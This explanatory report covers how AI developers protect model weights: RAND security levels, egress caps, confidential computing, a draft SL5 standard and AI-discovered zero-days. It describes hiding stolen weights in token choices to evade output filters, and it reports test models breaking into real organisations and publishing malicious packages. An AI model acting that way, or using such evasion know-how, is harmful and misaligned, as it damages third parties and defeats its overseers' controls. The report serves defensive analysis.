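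Even in research, somebody has to draw the boundary in the right place. Saving a checkpoint moves a file as large as the model, and releasing a new model means sending a full copy to every site that will serve it. If those transfers cross the boundary, the cap will either stop the work or have an exception large enough for a thief to steal the weights. An engineer who knows how training and serving move data can keep most of the transfers inside. For copies that have to cross the boundary, RAND proposes a conventional control in which several people, including a senior executive, approve each one.

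Anthropic has tried such limits. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security controls. Of the four it described at most length, it considered only this one unusual, calling it "a more unique, experimental control". The other three are two-person approval of access, stricter review of code changes and a rule that laptops run only approved programs. *Activating ASL3 protections*, a shorter account by Anthropic, says these three follow the best practice of other security-conscious organisations.

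That is good evidence that most of the work is conventional, at least against the non-state attackers Anthropic had in mind. Setting up the egress controls also had a conventional benefit, because Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic did not publish the limits. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed, and said it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks.

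### Checking that answers came from the model

An attacker who controls a server that answers customers can hide the weights in its answers instead of sending them as a recognisable file. Suppose the model rates "big" and "large" as about equally likely to come next. The hacked server could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer could read off the bits. This technique, called steganography, defeats filters that look for strange output, because every sentence reads normally.

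Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence based on how models choose words. The server picks each token according to the model's probabilities, using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice, so the developer records every request, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server recalculates a random sample of the answers. If the recalculation gives "large" but the customer received "big", something may be wrong.

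It may also be a rounding error. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order in which a GPU adds depends partly on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could come out differently for this reason, and a thief can hide data in the choice of those tokens.

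The method limits how much data the thief can hide. Where the checking server would accept *n* different tokens, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. That is zero bits if it would accept only one token and one bit if it would accept two. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this left the thief with less than 0.5 percent of the capacity available without checks, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. For the service that emits 10 billion tokens a day, the theft would take nearly 14 years instead of 25 days, or about 10 months if the thief could first compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size.

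Running the checks takes modest compute, because the checking server can read a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token, and it needs to check only a sample. The design relies on ordinary security work to stop an attacker from tampering with the checking server or the records, predicting which answers the server will check, or getting the weights out another way, such as through a side channel or a stolen disk.

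Turning mismatches into a usable alarm is harder. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine the evidence. In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest choice, which was to raise an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous, meaning both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top choices. An attacker who always picked from the top choices never set off the alarm, while rounding errors set it off in nearly every test run of normal traffic.

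Their replacement evaluates whole answers and considers how close the top candidates were at each mismatch, since rounding errors rarely change the result when one candidate is well ahead. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*), where *A* is 1 if the answer contained a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is an upper estimate of how often normal answers contain one, and *λ* sets the size of the step, so a suspicious answer raises the score and a clean one lowers it. In normal traffic the factor averages no more than 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the system runs. Allowing for errors in estimating *q* raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm to 1 percent.

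When the attacker didn't know the seeds, this test caught them after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, with no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seeds can deviate only at near-ties. On one of the four models, the test never caught this attacker within 250 answers, even when each token carried 0.03 bits. At that rate, the example service would take 72 years to leak a terabyte. The method protects small secrets much less well than large files, because leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

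This measure depends more than any other on the people who run models. In normal operation, between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of tokens failed to match, depending on the model and serving software. The two mixture-of-experts models had the highest rates, perhaps because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues advise calibrating each deployment separately, so a routine change to the serving software could make the alarm unreliable. The security team can investigate alarms, but it needs the engineers who run the service to tell it what normal traffic looks like.

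### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Encryption normally protects data in storage and on its way across a network. But a machine has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them, including the cloud company that owns it. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that an infrastructure provider can ordinarily read anything in its machines' memory.

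Confidential computing blocks that access. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator can't see into. It also produces a signed statement of which software is running there, a step called attestation. A separate key server checks the statement and releases the key to the weights only if it recognises the software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a thief would then have to break the same protections that keep customers' questions private.

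Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) identifies Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU that can keep data in a protected area while computing on it. That area covers the whole chip, including its memory. The ordinary processor that works with the GPU needs the same protection, because it starts each calculation and handles the weights and the customer's text. Large models also run across many GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond each chip to keep the weights from being exposed.

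The hardware has caught up with much of this since RAND's report. In mid-2024 RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but the GPU version wasn't ready for production. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a version that covers an entire server rack and would go on sale in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia says the rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It has since gone into production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle's cloud business among the first partners and adopters.

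Developers are building on the technology too. Cohere offers a service designed to hide customers' questions and answers from everyone who runs it, including Cohere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and risks for running models this way. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, says the approach is meant to protect model weights as well as users' data.

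According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the system should stop a cloud administrator from reading memory and an intruder from taking unencrypted weights off a disk, but it doesn't protect against physical attacks, side channels or a corrupt administrator of the key server. These attacks bypass the encryption. Published attacks on protected hardware in general include recovering keys that linger in memory after a computer loses power, and using a laser to make a chip malfunction. RAND wanted hardware to have built-in protection against physical attacks, which GPUs lacked in 2024. Without it, the developer depends on the guards at the data centre.

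Nvidia also excludes flaws in the program that runs the model. This exclusion matters most for the question of skills, because that program has to read the decrypted weights. A bug like the one in TorchServe, which let outsiders run their own code on the server, would put the attacker inside the protected area. Attestation wouldn't help, because the faulty program is the approved one and would pass the check.

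RAND proposes allowing only audited and signed code that can output nothing except the model's response. Cloud and hardware engineers can set up the protected machines, the attestation and the key server, much as they would for a bank. But they can't easily audit the usual ML software. RAND thinks popular ML platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other components, and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. A replacement has to be small enough to audit and fast enough to serve customers, so the people who write it need to know how models run on GPUs.

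Confidential computing also makes work harder for the developer's own staff. It blocks debuggers and administrative programs that attach from outside, and engineers have to submit each new version of the code for approval before it can receive the key. These restrictions are a bigger problem for researchers who rewrite their code several times a day than for a stable public service. A developer that uses confidential computing to serve customers may therefore still have to protect its research copies of the weights with interfaces, caps and locked rooms.

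## What changes when the attacker is a state

Interfaces, output limits and confidential computing take up only a few lines of RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4. Many of the other measures at SL4 and SL5 concern buildings, chips, spies and the private lives of staff. A developer preparing for state attackers therefore needs skills that neither a typical corporate security team nor a machine-learning team has.

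### What each level adds

RAND lists 164 measures across the five levels, counting at each level only the new ones. It files seven under "AI model resilience":

- SL2: training the model on hostile inputs, and altering each request before the model reads it, for example by adding a private prefix.
- SL3: detecting hostile inputs, and limiting how many requests one account can make.
- SL4: detecting hostile outputs, and reworking the model's output before it leaves.
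- SL5: taking the same time over every answer, so that the timing reveals nothing about the calculation.

Twelve measures elsewhere in the benchmarks are also AI-specific. SL2 has one, tracking copies of the weights. SL3 has four, three for the narrow interfaces and one for blocking malicious queries. SL4 has six, which are hardware limits on output, confidential computing, special hardware for external connections, research into attacks on the interfaces, and two kinds of test in which the company tries to smuggle out its own weights. SL5 has one, adding noise and time delays to defeat side-channel attacks.

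It is unclear whether some of these are AI-specific. A network engineer could run the smuggling tests, for example, though an ML specialist might think of better ways to disguise the file. Counting such cases as AI-specific may make the work look less conventional than it is.

The other 145 measures are conventional, but 36 of them belong to fields that most corporate security teams rarely work in: secure facilities, counterintelligence (detecting and thwarting spies), hardware assurance (checking that chips and devices contain nothing hidden) and zero-day research.

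| Level | New measures | "AI model resilience" | Other AI-specific | Specialist fields | Ordinary security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| SL2 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| SL3 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 28 |
| SL4 | 41 | 2 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| SL5 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 164 | 7 | 12 | 36 | 109 |

AI-specific measures make up 12 percent of the whole list, close to the share of attack vectors that RAND labels AI-specific. Their share rises to 20 percent at SL4 and drops back to 12 percent at SL5. The drop makes sense because the main measure at SL5 is to disconnect the weights from the outside world except where customers need them. Engineers can disconnect a network without knowing much about what runs on it.

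The bigger change is within conventional security. Ordinary measures such as passwords, software updates and staff training make up all of SL1 but only a third of SL4 and a quarter of SL5. The specialist fields contribute nothing at the two lowest levels, but 46 percent of the new measures at SL4 and 65 percent at SL5.

| Specialist field | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure facilities and isolated networks | 3 | 8 | 7 | Sweeping rooms for hidden devices; supervising everyone who enters |
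| Counterintelligence | 2 | 7 | 1 | Testing employees' integrity; vetting investors |
| Hardware assurance | 1 | 3 | 2 | Auditing the code inside hardware; mathematically verifying key components |
| Zero-day research | 0 | 1 | 1 | Searching for unknown flaws before an attacker finds them |

The boundary between ordinary and specialist work is a matter of judgement, since banks also have guards, entry logs and rules about devices. If all seven measures of that kind at SL4 and SL5 count as ordinary, the specialist share of the two levels falls from 52 to 40 percent, slightly below the ordinary share of 43 percent. AI-specific measures are the smallest share either way, at 17 percent.

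The numbers also don't reflect effort. An automatic screen lock counts as one measure, and so does auditing the source code of all the hardware in employees' devices. Zero-day research has only two entries, but it requires a team that can find flaws the makers of widely used software have missed.

The AI-specific total is low partly because the field is young. RAND left out several AI-specific defences, such as removing some of a model's weights (pruning), because there was little evidence that they worked. It expected its AI-specific recommendations to change rapidly, so a later edition might well include more.

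### Attacks that need a state

RAND judged that eight of its 38 attack vectors are likely infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers, syndicates and ordinary insiders, but feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered those eight vectors.

Probably none of the eight vectors is AI-specific. Three of the five AI-specific vectors score 4 for a syndicate, which rules them out. The other two are model extraction and distillation. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could use the attack it counters. Its limit on requests per account, an obvious defence against both attacks, first appears at SL3, which suggests RAND thought syndicates could carry them out too.

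The same reasoning suggests what some of the eight are. Investor vetting starts at SL4, which points to attacks that use leverage over the whole organisation. The ability to discover zero-days also starts there, which points to attackers who hold many zero-days. Protection against TEMPEST attacks, which spy on the signals that electronic equipment gives off, starts there too. Military takeover is probably also among the eight, because it needs an army. Inferences from where RAND put its defences are less certain than the number eight, because RAND sometimes moved a measure after consulting its experts.

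A state is also better at the attacks criminals use. RAND cites press reports that US agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and that North Korea spends an estimated $400 million to $800 million a year on such operations. The FBI director implied in 2023 that China employed more than 175,000 hackers.

A state can spread the price of an attack tool over many operations. A security team might assume that few attackers would spend $500,000 on a way to take over one employee's computer through the Chrome browser. But a state that already owns such a tool doesn't have to pay for it again. The main drawback of reusing it is the risk that somebody notices the attack and fixes the flaw, which would spoil the tool for other operations.

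Defenders therefore have to assume that an attacker can get through any single product. RAND responds by requiring independent layers of security, each of which has to hold if the others fail, with two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two layers, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. But a state can keep trying. Ten separate attempts would have about a 48 percent chance of at least one success against four layers, and about a 4 percent chance against eight.

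This arithmetic works only if the layers are independent. If four layers run on the same operating system, a single zero-day in it may defeat them all. At SL4, RAND also wants the security team to have experience with state attackers, because states have extensive capabilities that other attackers lack. At the most critical points, it wants protections built into dedicated hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware.

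### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" because products already on the market and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several of the necessary measures did not exist yet. RAND avoided any that would need new scientific research, so the obstacle was mostly engineering and time, though some of the work might take years. It also thought developers would probably need help from the national security community.

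Serving customers is the hardest part. A public service has to exchange data with the internet, so its copies of the weights can't stay on the completely isolated network where RAND would keep all the others. For those copies, RAND recommended developing something like a hardware security module, the sealed device in which banks keep payment keys, with an interface designed for machine learning. A hardware specialist could make the device resist tampering, but it would take people who know how models run to decide what it should be able to compute and to make it fast enough for a frontier model.

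Some of RAND's experts did not accept the premise, either because they thought the SL3 measures would stop any state or because they thought nothing would. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which mattered most.

If SL3 is enough against a state, a developer can rely mainly on good commercial security staff and some ML specialists. If no security level is enough, most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted, and the remaining options are to deter states from stealing weights or to not build models that would be dangerous in their hands.

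Past breaches are strong evidence against optimism about keeping state attackers out. RAND points to successful attacks on US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect that hackers tied to China got into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, which have much more experience with foreign spies than any AI company does.

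The pessimists' case is weaker than these examples suggest. A breach shows that a defence failed once, but failed attacks rarely become public, so nobody outside government can compare how often attacks succeed and fail. Imperfect defences can also be worthwhile. A state can afford only a handful of its most expensive operations, and a developer that forces it to use one has already removed the threat from the hundred or more ordinary operations it could run each year.

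### A first draft of an SL5 standard

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit, has been trying since March 2025 to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into something a company could build. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer that decided it was necessary could implement it within six months.

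The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay lists only what to add or change, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see how SL5 differs. The draft covers ten of the catalogue's control families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

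The choice of a general catalogue is itself evidence for the claim that protecting weights is mostly conventional. Much of the draft would be familiar to someone who has protected government secrets:

| Area | Mostly borrowed | New or substantially changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites | Isolated "weight enclaves"; a physical limit on data leaving them |
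| Buildings | Rooms built to the US government's rules for top-secret material, with shielding and double-door entrances | Possible extra rules for AI data centres |
| Machines | Secure key storage; protection against tampering | AI chips that can lock out the computer they are attached to; encrypted links between those chips |
| Staff | Five grades of vetting and monitoring; two people for critical operations | Grades based partly on access to the most capable models |
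| Suppliers | Lists of approved manufacturers; checks for counterfeit parts | Screening of outside data for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model |

The weight enclaves require the most AI knowledge. Anything that uses the weights directly, including training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings, has to happen inside an enclave, where only tested and signed code can run. Each enclave occupies a single site. If a transfer would exceed the limit on outgoing data, staff have to carry the data on an encrypted drive.

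This rule could prevent a developer from training one model across several data centres, because the sites would normally exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work if couriers carried the updates between sites once a day, but they call this speculative. A security engineer can write the rule, but finding out whether a model would still learn properly under it requires a machine-learning experiment.

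The draft also describes a threat that signing code does not remove. An attacker may be able to combine several approved operations into one that nobody would have approved. For instance, one operation might copy some weights into a working area, and another might return the contents of that area. A chip could guard against this by checking both its tasks and their order. Another possible remedy is to allow only large, pre-assembled GPU programs and to verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. Both remedies require detailed knowledge of chip security and of the calculations inside a model.

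The draft differs from RAND on serving customers. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, for which a model is worth more for internal work than for sale. Such a company could isolate its network completely, because the network would have to support only development, training and internal use. A developer that wanted to sell access to the same model would still face the problem that RAND hoped to solve with a new device.

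### Is the hardest work outside both fields?

Counterintelligence, hardware assurance, zero-day research and secure facilities dominate the highest levels of RAND's lists. The unsolved problems in the SL5 draft only partly support the view that the hardest problems are also in these fields and that ML specialists have little to contribute against states.

Thiergart and colleagues name three consequential open questions. Two belong to established security fields. They are whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's powers, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. The third is whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to poison or manipulate a model. They say that current methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a real solution needs research breakthroughs. In the meantime, the draft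 requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it.

Poisoned data matters less for stealing weights than for sabotage, so the exception is smaller if theft is the only concern. The hardware problems remain, because a developer cannot protect weights in use without chips that resist both spies and physical attack. Specialists in chip security will do most of the work of designing those chips, but they will need help from people who know which calculations the chips must allow.

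Outside experts place even more of the burden on governments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security mattered most. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and systems for sharing information about threats second. Confidential computing ranked fourth, partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

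A developer cannot deter a foreign state by itself, however many engineers it hires. It also needs help to get classified warnings and to fund security measures too expensive for a single company to justify commercially, two of the gaps that Gekker and colleagues want governments to fill. Several members of the team work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the paper discloses. That calls for some caution about the high rank of auditing, which came seventh, but less about deterrence, which Irregular doesn't sell.

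The ranking covers AI security in general, including problems unrelated to weight theft, such as using AI to write safer code. It also measures importance rather than difficulty. Still, deterrence would make little sense as the top priority if the people consulted believed better engineering alone could keep states out.

### Where developers stand

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, for an article on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, that both companies were at or just below SL3, which isn't meant to stop states (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 4 December 2026).

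Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched security at both companies, went further and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports three changes that Rosen said would help: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling supply chains more strictly and limiting employees' access to sensitive information.

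All three are conventional measures, but they belong to different levels of RAND's scale. SL3 already requires tight control over access to weights and suppliers whose security matches the developer's own. Isolation of weight storage begins at SL4 and is complete only at SL5. If Rosen is right, the companies have unfinished work at SL3 and much more to do at the levels above it.

Rosen acknowledged that these changes could slow the development of new models. Limiting access without stopping important experiments takes people who know the research.

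Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't see whether a control works as described or covers every machine. An assessment made without access could be too generous or too harsh.

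The precise rating also means less than it may appear to. RAND said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed about whether SL3 should be slightly stricter or slightly looser. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is well within the range of their disagreement.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days outside the scope of its protections. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, met the standard of protecting against such attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, explains that the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

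Anthropic could still meet SL3 while excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it defends against. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, but its typical example is a disgruntled employee with real access and limited money or skill. An engineer trained and equipped by a foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop, so Anthropic's defences might stop most insiders like RAND's example and still fail against a recruited one.

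The risk report lists ten controls that protect weights:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a rule that only approved programs can run
- physical security keys
- authorisation of individual devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store data
- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring for unusual activity
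- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved locations

Of the ten controls, only the limit on outgoing data depends much on knowing how models run. The other nine would suit a bank or a cloud company. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so the list shows what kind of work the company does but not how well each control performs.

Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps sophisticated attackers. And as developers make it harder to obtain a model's abilities in other ways, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

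Progress on the RAND scale appears to have been slow. In July 2025, the proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met SL3. Seventeen months later, the two leading American developers were reportedly at that level or just short of it. Different people made the two judgements, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement precisely, but neither judgement places any company near SL4.

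Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, argued in the Financial Times article that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wanted the government to contribute classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A legal requirement could make developers accept slower research, while only a government can tell them what its intelligence agencies know about a particular attacker.

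Time may be the tightest constraint. Specialised chips take years to design, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers who wait until the design is finished will be too late to influence it. The task force hopes to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and this is the use of AI that the draft standard is mainly meant to protect.

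## AI that finds vulnerabilities and AI agents with inside access

RAND asks developers to search their own systems for zero-days only from SL4, the first level meant to stop states. That made sense in 2024, when finding such flaws took rare skill or a lot of money. Language models can now do much of this work for a few thousand dollars. Developers have also given models broad permissions inside their own systems, so the insider who misuses access to the weights may be an AI agent. Both changes make it harder to say which security work is conventional.

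### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user tells it to. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They started each copy of the model on a different file to avoid duplicates, then had a final copy check whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

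The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The team ran the search about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and the runs also turned up several dozen other findings.

The bigger change was in exploits, the working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in part of the Firefox browser but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine small footholds into a complete attack. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model overnight for a way to run code on someone else's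 machine and have a complete exploit the next morning.

Many of the findings would not help someone steal weights. Crashing a server, for example, doesn't reveal what is on it. Flaws in the software that separates cloud customers' virtual machines are more relevant, because developers often run models in the cloud. Mythos Preview found one that let a customer's machine write into the host's memory, but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

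The team counted thousands more flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. When Anthropic published the results, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, show how hard the patching can be. On 21 October PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. In one of them, a request that used up its allowed memory at a critical moment could make PHP keep half-prepared data and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

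PHP's security team had known about that flaw since 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the team couldn't agree on a fix because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new ways to crash it. Nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack, so the work kept stalling. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers at the security company Calif then built working exploits with the help of AI. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and two other security companies found them too. For the older flaw, AI helped mainly by showing that it was dangerous.

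The fix took another ten weeks. In the last few days, rumours spread on social media, Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and a distributor released the patch early. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, but attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before users could install the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release.

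The feared wave of mass hacking mostly didn't come, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. But on 25 October a suspected China-linked attacker combined the PHP2Shell flaws with a flaw in Linux and took full control of 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The security company Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them.

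### What cheap zero-days give weaker attackers

RAND assumes a criminal syndicate (OC3) can spend up to $1 million on one operation. The OpenBSD search would cost 2 percent of that, while RAND's example of a tool for taking over an employee's computer through Chrome would cost half, at $500,000. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's cost advantage, because the Chrome tool gives control of a computer and the OpenBSD flaw only crashes one. Still, a syndicate that could afford one expensive zero-day in 2024 may now be able to afford dozens of AI searches.

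This matters most for layered defences. Suppose a syndicate has a 20 percent chance of getting through each of the two independent layers that RAND requires at SL3, and so a 4 percent chance of getting through both. If cheap zero-days raise its chance against each layer to 50 percent, its chance of getting through both rises to 25 percent, and the developer needs five layers to bring the risk back to 4 percent or less. A developer that meets SL3's requirements may therefore no longer stop the attackers SL3 was designed for, so it would be sensible to start searching for zero-days at SL3 instead of SL4.

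A syndicate with cheap zero-days still can't put legal pressure on employees' families abroad, buy influence through investors or send soldiers, as a state can. Once inside, it also has to find the weights and move a very large file out unnoticed, though a zero-day may help with some of those steps.

The evidence that weaker attackers have already gained this much is mixed. The PHP2Shell attackers had AI tools, but they may also have had state backing. Anthropic's untrained engineers are better evidence that skill matters less, but they used a model that most criminals couldn't get. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) describes a more worrying case, which Google's threat analysts reported in November. An AI agent read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed and breached a server, with no human directing it.

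### Better patching or more AI in defence?

One response to zero-days becoming easier to find is to do conventional security faster and more thoroughly. The attackers in the October case listed about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, then narrowed the list to 240 targets by location and software version. A company that had closed its management page to outsiders wasn't on the list, even if it didn't know about PHP2Shell. Removing unnecessary entry points protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

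Many internet-facing systems also run outdated software. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. According to Greig, at least 758,000 of them used versions too old to receive fixes, and only 85,000 had the newest release available before the emergency patches. The figures don't show how many systems were vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable ones might never be patched.

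Anthropic chose mostly conventional measures, even though it had one of the best tools for finding flaws. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also retired old infrastructure and isolated its workloads more tightly. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy.

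One argument for using AI in defence is that attackers can run the same searches. Several teams found the PHP flaws independently, so a developer that doesn't examine its own software may be the last to learn of its flaws. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers may have the advantage at first, but they expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to software until it breaks.

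People also have to check and fix the flaws that AI finds. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. The team is a small group of volunteers and contractors. If AI produces reports faster than people can check them, finding more flaws mainly lengthens the queue, and the limit becomes the number of people who understand the software well enough to judge a bug and repair it safely.

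Those people don't have to be machine-learning researchers. Carlini and colleagues' instructions to Mythos Preview amounted to a request to find a security flaw. According to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*, the foundation gave its six-month post of Ecosystem AI Security Engineer in Residence to Volker Dusch, who manages PHP releases and used to maintain a popular testing tool. The exception is the developer's own ML stack, where a patch to the code that runs a model on GPUs can slow the service or slightly change the model's calculations. Someone who knows how the model runs has to test the patch.

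### When models under test entered real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

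All four happened during hacking exercises that the same outside company had built around fictional targets. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models then broke into real organisations, mostly with basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious impact when it got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic was more concerned about the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed anything. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

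Anthropic initially said, in July, that these were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developer intends). The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

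Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also thinks that cutting the test environments off from the internet as planned, a conventional safeguard, would have prevented all four incidents.

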